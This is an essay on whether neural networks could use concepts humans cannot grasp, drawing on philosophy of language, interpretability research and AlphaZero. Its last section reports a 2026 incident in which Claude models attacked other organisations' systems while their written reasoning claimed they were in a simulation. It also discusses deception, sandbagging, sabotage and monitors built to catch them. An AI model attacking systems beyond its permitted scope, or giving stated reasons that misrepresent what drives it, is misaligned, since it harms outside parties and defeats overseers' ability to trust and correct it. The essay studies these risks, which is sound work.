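*How to Speak an Alien Language* (Richardson 2026), a reply to Eklund, argues that human languages can represent anything that any language can. If angels spoke an alien language and used the word "flurg", we could introduce our own word, *F*, that refers to whatever the angels refer to with "flurg".

Eklund had anticipated this move and thought it wasn't enough. *F* may refer to the right thing, but it doesn't present that thing in the way the angels' word does. Similarly, a single letter, "A", could have the same meaning as "Socrates is wise", but only the sentence seems to show that an object has a property. Richardson answers that the letter can show this too. We could let the crossbar stand for Socrates, the upside-down V for being wise, and the join between them for the fact that Socrates is wise. Since the marks don't prevent this, we can also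 stipulate that *F* has whatever structure matters in the angels' word.

The letter works because we already know about Socrates and wisdom, and can match each of its parts to one of them. Richardson admits that he can't construct such a match for "flurg", because he would have to describe the alien structure in his own terms. He also allows that these stipulations may be impossible in practice, and claims only that nothing rules them out in principle. So *F* may express everything that "flurg" expresses without helping us understand it.

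Richardson largely agrees, and concludes that we lack understanding. Philosophers disagree about what it takes to understand someone's words. On an *indirect* view, you understand an utterance if you know that it means such and such. On a *direct* view, hearing it has to make you think the thought it expresses. A human could understand the angels indirectly, by knowing that "flurg" refers to what *F* refers to, but might be unable to think the thought itself. Richardson therefore proposes that a language is alien if people could directly understand it only with mental resources they don't need for familiar languages.

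A language that is alien in this sense may still be learnable. Richardson's example is a language that we could understand only by forming mental images. If familiar languages never require us to form images, this language would be alien, but people who can picture things might still learn it. He separately allows for *ineffable* facts, which humans can't represent in thought at all. Our ability to introduce new words doesn't rule these out. A community can give a word a meaning by agreeing to use it, but it isn't clear that agreement could enable anyone to think a new thought.

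His argument turns a question about languages into one about human minds. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the hopeful answer the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*. In its weaker form, the principle is that people could understand most of what matters for the behaviour of suitable intelligent systems, given as much time as they needed and good explanations, notes and other aids. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present the principle as a conjecture and offer no argument for it, but they think the attempt to explain networks to humans depends on it.

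They compare it with the idea that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, and hope that some minds are similarly universal, each able to understand anything the others could. But simulating a system is much easier than understanding it. A person could carry out a language model's calculations by hand, although for a model with 2 billion weights, at one multiplication per second, each token would take over 60 years. At the end she would have the model's answer but might have no idea why it was right. Nagel's nine-year-olds, who could never learn most of mathematics, are a reason to doubt that every mind that can explain some things can explain everything.

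### Counting the distinctions

Pierucci and colleagues approach the question from inside the network. They call the set of all distinctions that a model represents and uses *M*. *H* is the part of *M* that people can adequately relate to their own concepts, and *X* is the rest:

$$X=M\setminus H .$$

*X* contains the xeno-representations, if there are any. Whether a distinction belongs to *X* depends on what we count as having an adequate concept. An idea that AlphaZero discovered might have belonged to *X* until grandmasters learned it, and to *H* afterwards. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use similar sets, but count a concept as alien only if humans could never comprehend it. So *X* might be large today even if no concept is alien in their sense.

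The argument that *X* could be large starts with a count of possible descriptions and properties. Any finite description is a string of symbols, and we can put all such strings in a numbered list. Pierucci and colleagues treat a network's possible internal states as infinite in number, and define a property as any set of these states. Cantor's theorem shows that there are too many such sets to put in a numbered list. There are therefore more properties than descriptions, so some properties have no description.

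A real network has finitely many states, so a long enough list of states can describe any property. In a very small network, short descriptions are enough. Two on-off units have four possible states and therefore $2^4=16$ properties, all of which are easy to describe, such as "exactly one unit is on" and "the units match".

As the network grows, the descriptions get longer. Listing which of its *N* states have a property takes *N* bits, one for each state. Most properties have no description much shorter than this, because there are far fewer short strings than properties. Whatever language we use, fewer than one property in a thousand can have a description more than ten bits shorter than its list. Forty on-off units have about 1.1 trillion states, so a typical property of them needs a description of about 137 gigabytes.

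Forty light switches have exactly as many properties, but we don't take that as a reason to think they have alien concepts. The number of properties is the number of ways to divide up a set of states, which isn't evidence that anything uses a division we would struggle to describe.

A network can also use only a tiny fraction of the possible divisions. An activation made up of 2,000 16-bit numbers has $2^{32{,}000}$ possible states, and a list with one entry for each could never exist. But a model with 2 billion 16-bit weights fits in a file of about 4 gigabytes, and this file determines how the model responds to every state. We can therefore specify any distinction the model uses by giving the file and saying where in the model to look. This description is unhelpful, but it is vastly shorter than the list.

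Pierucci and colleagues concede much of this. They say that most of these divisions are arbitrary cuts or noise and shouldn't count as representations, and that how a model's representations relate to the properties we can describe "remains a question about the trained system". For finite networks, they accept that the real issue is how long or complicated a description would be.

A rule's length is a poor sign of its strangeness, though. A network that recognises cats may apply a rule that would take gigabytes to state exactly in terms of pixels, yet "cat" is one of the first words many children learn. Pierucci and colleagues also appeal to theorems which show that large enough networks can approximate a very wide range of functions. These functions need not make sense to humans, but the theorems too concern what networks could do, not what training leads them to do.

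### How to search for something nobody can describe

Whether any network uses such a distinction is therefore a matter for experiment. Pierucci and colleagues propose to look for internal structures that meet three conditions:

- Researchers can find the structure again in different contexts.
- Interventions on it have a reliable effect on the model.
- Attempts to say what it means give weak or unstable results, while the structure itself stays the same.

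As precautions, they suggest comparing each intervention with an equally large change in a random direction, and testing any promising structure on data that wasn't used to find it. The effect doesn't have to be meaningful to people. For example, a structure might make it more likely that the first and fifteenth words of a text both contain the letter *a*.

The first condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because sparse autoencoders that differ only in their random starting values often learn different features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that we should treat these features as a useful way to break down activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses. A researcher who relied on a single autoencoder could therefore mistake distinctions introduced by the autoencoder for distinctions the model uses.

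Meeting the third condition shows only that the descriptions people have tried so far don't work. Researchers who knew only the words "black" and "white" would have found the Othello network's way of sorting discs stable, important to its moves and difficult to label, but "mine" and "theirs" turned out to describe it. In Gemma 2 2B, the features that promoted odd tokens might also have looked like good candidates until researchers noticed that these features affected the model's confidence. A convincing candidate would have to resist many attempts to explain it, including attempts to teach it to people through examples.

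Nobody has yet confirmed a machine distinction that has no human counterpart. Pierucci and colleagues propose a search for such distinctions but report no results, and they say that the structures they list are hypothetical. One of these, the "echoid", makes distant words share a letter, and they admit that people could describe it completely. Another responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a law, and a late step that changes the result of a computer program. The phrase "something that overturns an expectation" describes all of these quite well. They reply that the model might be tracking something more exact, which this phrase only approximates. That could be true, but we would need to see cases where the phrase applies and the structure doesn't respond, or the reverse.

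They also ask what lies halfway between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A network can represent both as lists of numbers, so we can average them to find a midpoint. They acknowledge that this midpoint matters only if the model does something systematic with it. Until somebody shows that it does, the example gives us no reason to think the model draws a distinction that humans lack.

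### Why researchers mostly find familiar concepts

Pierucci and colleagues ask why researchers keep finding sentiment, grammar and refusal if networks could represent so many strange things. They call this a "Fermi paradox", after the physicist Enrico Fermi's question about why we see no sign of extraterrestrials. They answer that researchers mostly look for familiar things. Probes need labels that people supply, and even methods that start without labels tend to get credit for finding features that people can name. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* similarly observes that researchers typically match what they find inside models to everyday psychological categories.

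The paradox may begin from an exaggeration. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports that many features are hard to interpret or don't fit neatly into human categories. Researchers have found many things they can't name, including many of the patterns in Gemma 2 2B, but they haven't found one that they have good reason to think can't be named.

Familiar concepts might also be common because language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and then from human instructions and preferences. Pierucci and colleagues accept that this training should create a large overlap with human concepts, but see no reason to think it would make the overlap complete.

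AlphaZero is a useful comparison because it learned chess without human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) note that earlier researchers looked for human chess concepts in the program and found some. Schut and colleagues then searched without human labels and found ideas that they taught to grandmasters.

| | Search for known human concepts | Search without human labels |
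|---|---|---|
| Language models, which learned from human text | Sentiment, grammar, refusal and many others | Neurons that are mostly easy to describe, and some features that nobody has explained |
| AlphaZero, which learned by playing itself | Human-like chess concepts | Ideas that play a larger part in its games than in human ones |

For both kinds of system, the searches without labels found more unfamiliar things, which supports Pierucci and colleagues' explanation. But the neurons also support the explanation from training, because nobody chose them for being easy to understand. The evidence from neurons calls for some caution, since even a vague or slightly wrong description of a neuron could be enough to tell the passages that activate it from random text.

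The human-like concepts in AlphaZero suggest a third explanation, that different learners can arrive at the same concepts because they face the same task. A program can discover the value of keeping the king safe without studying human games. This fits Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, by which some concepts must carry over between minds that make the same predictions about the same world.

Even AlphaZero's unfamiliar ideas were not very alien. In one position, most players would continue their attack on the king's side by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to regroup its pieces on the other side. Schut and colleagues say that its new concepts often combine known chess ideas in ways that go against traditional principles. Pierucci and colleagues would not count a new combination as a xeno-representation, since we can understand it through its familiar parts,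 as we understand a mermaid by combining a human with a fish.

Scores for how interpretable a network's features are can't settle the matter either. If a network with random weights scores about as well as a trained one, as *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports, high scores don't show that training gave the network human concepts. The scores might instead reflect the text that researchers feed in. Even a random network responds differently to different words, and people will recognise what those words have in common.

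A better experiment would train networks of the same design on human text and on data that no human wrote, such as weather measurements, then search both for concepts in the same way, without labels. The search should find far fewer familiar concepts in the second network if they come from the training data, and about as many in both if they come from the search method.

### Does knowing what it does amount to understanding it?

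Suppose researchers find a structure that meets all three conditions. They know which proofs, pieces of music and conversations activate it, which other structures it resembles, and how it changes the model's plans and choice of words. Pierucci and colleagues suggest that this knowledge could count as a kind of understanding, even if nobody can say what the structure represents.

One could plausibly go further and claim that nothing is missing, because a feature's causes and effects may be all there is to know about it. Physicists learned what electric charge is by finding out how charged things behave. If someone knew all of this and still complained that we don't know what charge is, it would be hard to say what else they wanted.

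But it matters how the researchers know these things. One might have a detector that beeps whenever the structure is active, and a long record of past beeps. Another might be able to read a new text and predict whether the detector will beep. The first can only refer to the structure, while the second seems to have learned the distinction. This is roughly Richardson's contrast between knowing what a word refers to and being able to think with it.

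If people can reach the second stage, they could introduce a word for what they have learned, and the structure would then belong in *H*. It would have been untranslatable only in the sense that the old vocabulary had no word for it, as with Kuhn's historian who learns to use "phlogiston". A structure could stay in *X* permanently only if people always had to rely on the detector and its records, however much they studied them.

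Research on smell gives some idea of the early stages. Pierucci and colleagues describe a network that maps molecules by how they smell. The map also predicts how the nerves and behaviour of distantly related animals respond to those molecules. People have few words for smells, but researchers can use such a map without naming its dimensions, and they can sniff the molecules to learn what neighbours on the map have in common. Nobody could do this with a gas that an electronic sensor detects but no human can smell. We would depend on the sensor, although we could still describe the gas chemically.

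### What safety tests could miss

People who test AI systems for danger look for behaviours they can already name, such as deception, power-seeking, flattery and deliberately doing badly on a test. Pierucci and colleagues agree that these categories are indispensable, but worry that they may not cover everything that drives a system's behaviour. Ordinary psychology might have no word for what a model acts on, such as some combination of how closely people are watching, which tools it has and how uncertain it is. Testers would then see what looked like scheming or obedience and misjudge when it would happen again.

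Cappelen and Dever raise the opposite worry, that a machine might lack a concept humans have. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being, but we couldn't give this rule to a system that had no concept of injury. They suggest looking for a concept in the system that is suitably related to ours, for instance by checking whether facts about human flourishing determine what that concept means.

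In 2026, Anthropic told Claude models that they were working in simulated environments with no internet access, but a faulty setup let them reach other organisations' systems. One model, Claude Mythos 5, kept writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence to the contrary. Making the truth clearer didn't reliably stop its attacks, and Anthropic warned against inferring what the model believed from what it wrote. Pierucci and colleagues say this is not evidence of a xeno-representation. It is better evidence that a model's stated reasons can be a poor guide to what causes its behaviour, which could happen even if every cause were familiar.

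Their concern is more plausible for systems that learn from one another. They cite experiments by Lee, Cho and Kiela, in which programs that had learned to communicate in human language drifted away from it once researchers rewarded them only for succeeding at another task. If a model's concepts stay familiar because it learns from human text, long training of this kind might make them less familiar. But the programs could have been expressing ordinary concepts in a strange code, so the drift alone doesn't show that they had acquired concepts that humans lack.

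Pierucci and colleagues recommend that monitors also track structures nobody has interpreted, provided that they reliably predict what a model will do. This could work even if every such structure later turned out to have a plain English name. If one pattern nearly always appeared shortly before a model sabotaged its task, a monitor could raise the alarm without anyone knowing what the pattern meant. But people would first have to recognise some of the model's actions as sabotage, so the monitor would still depend on human categories to identify the harm, though not to describe the pattern that preceded it.
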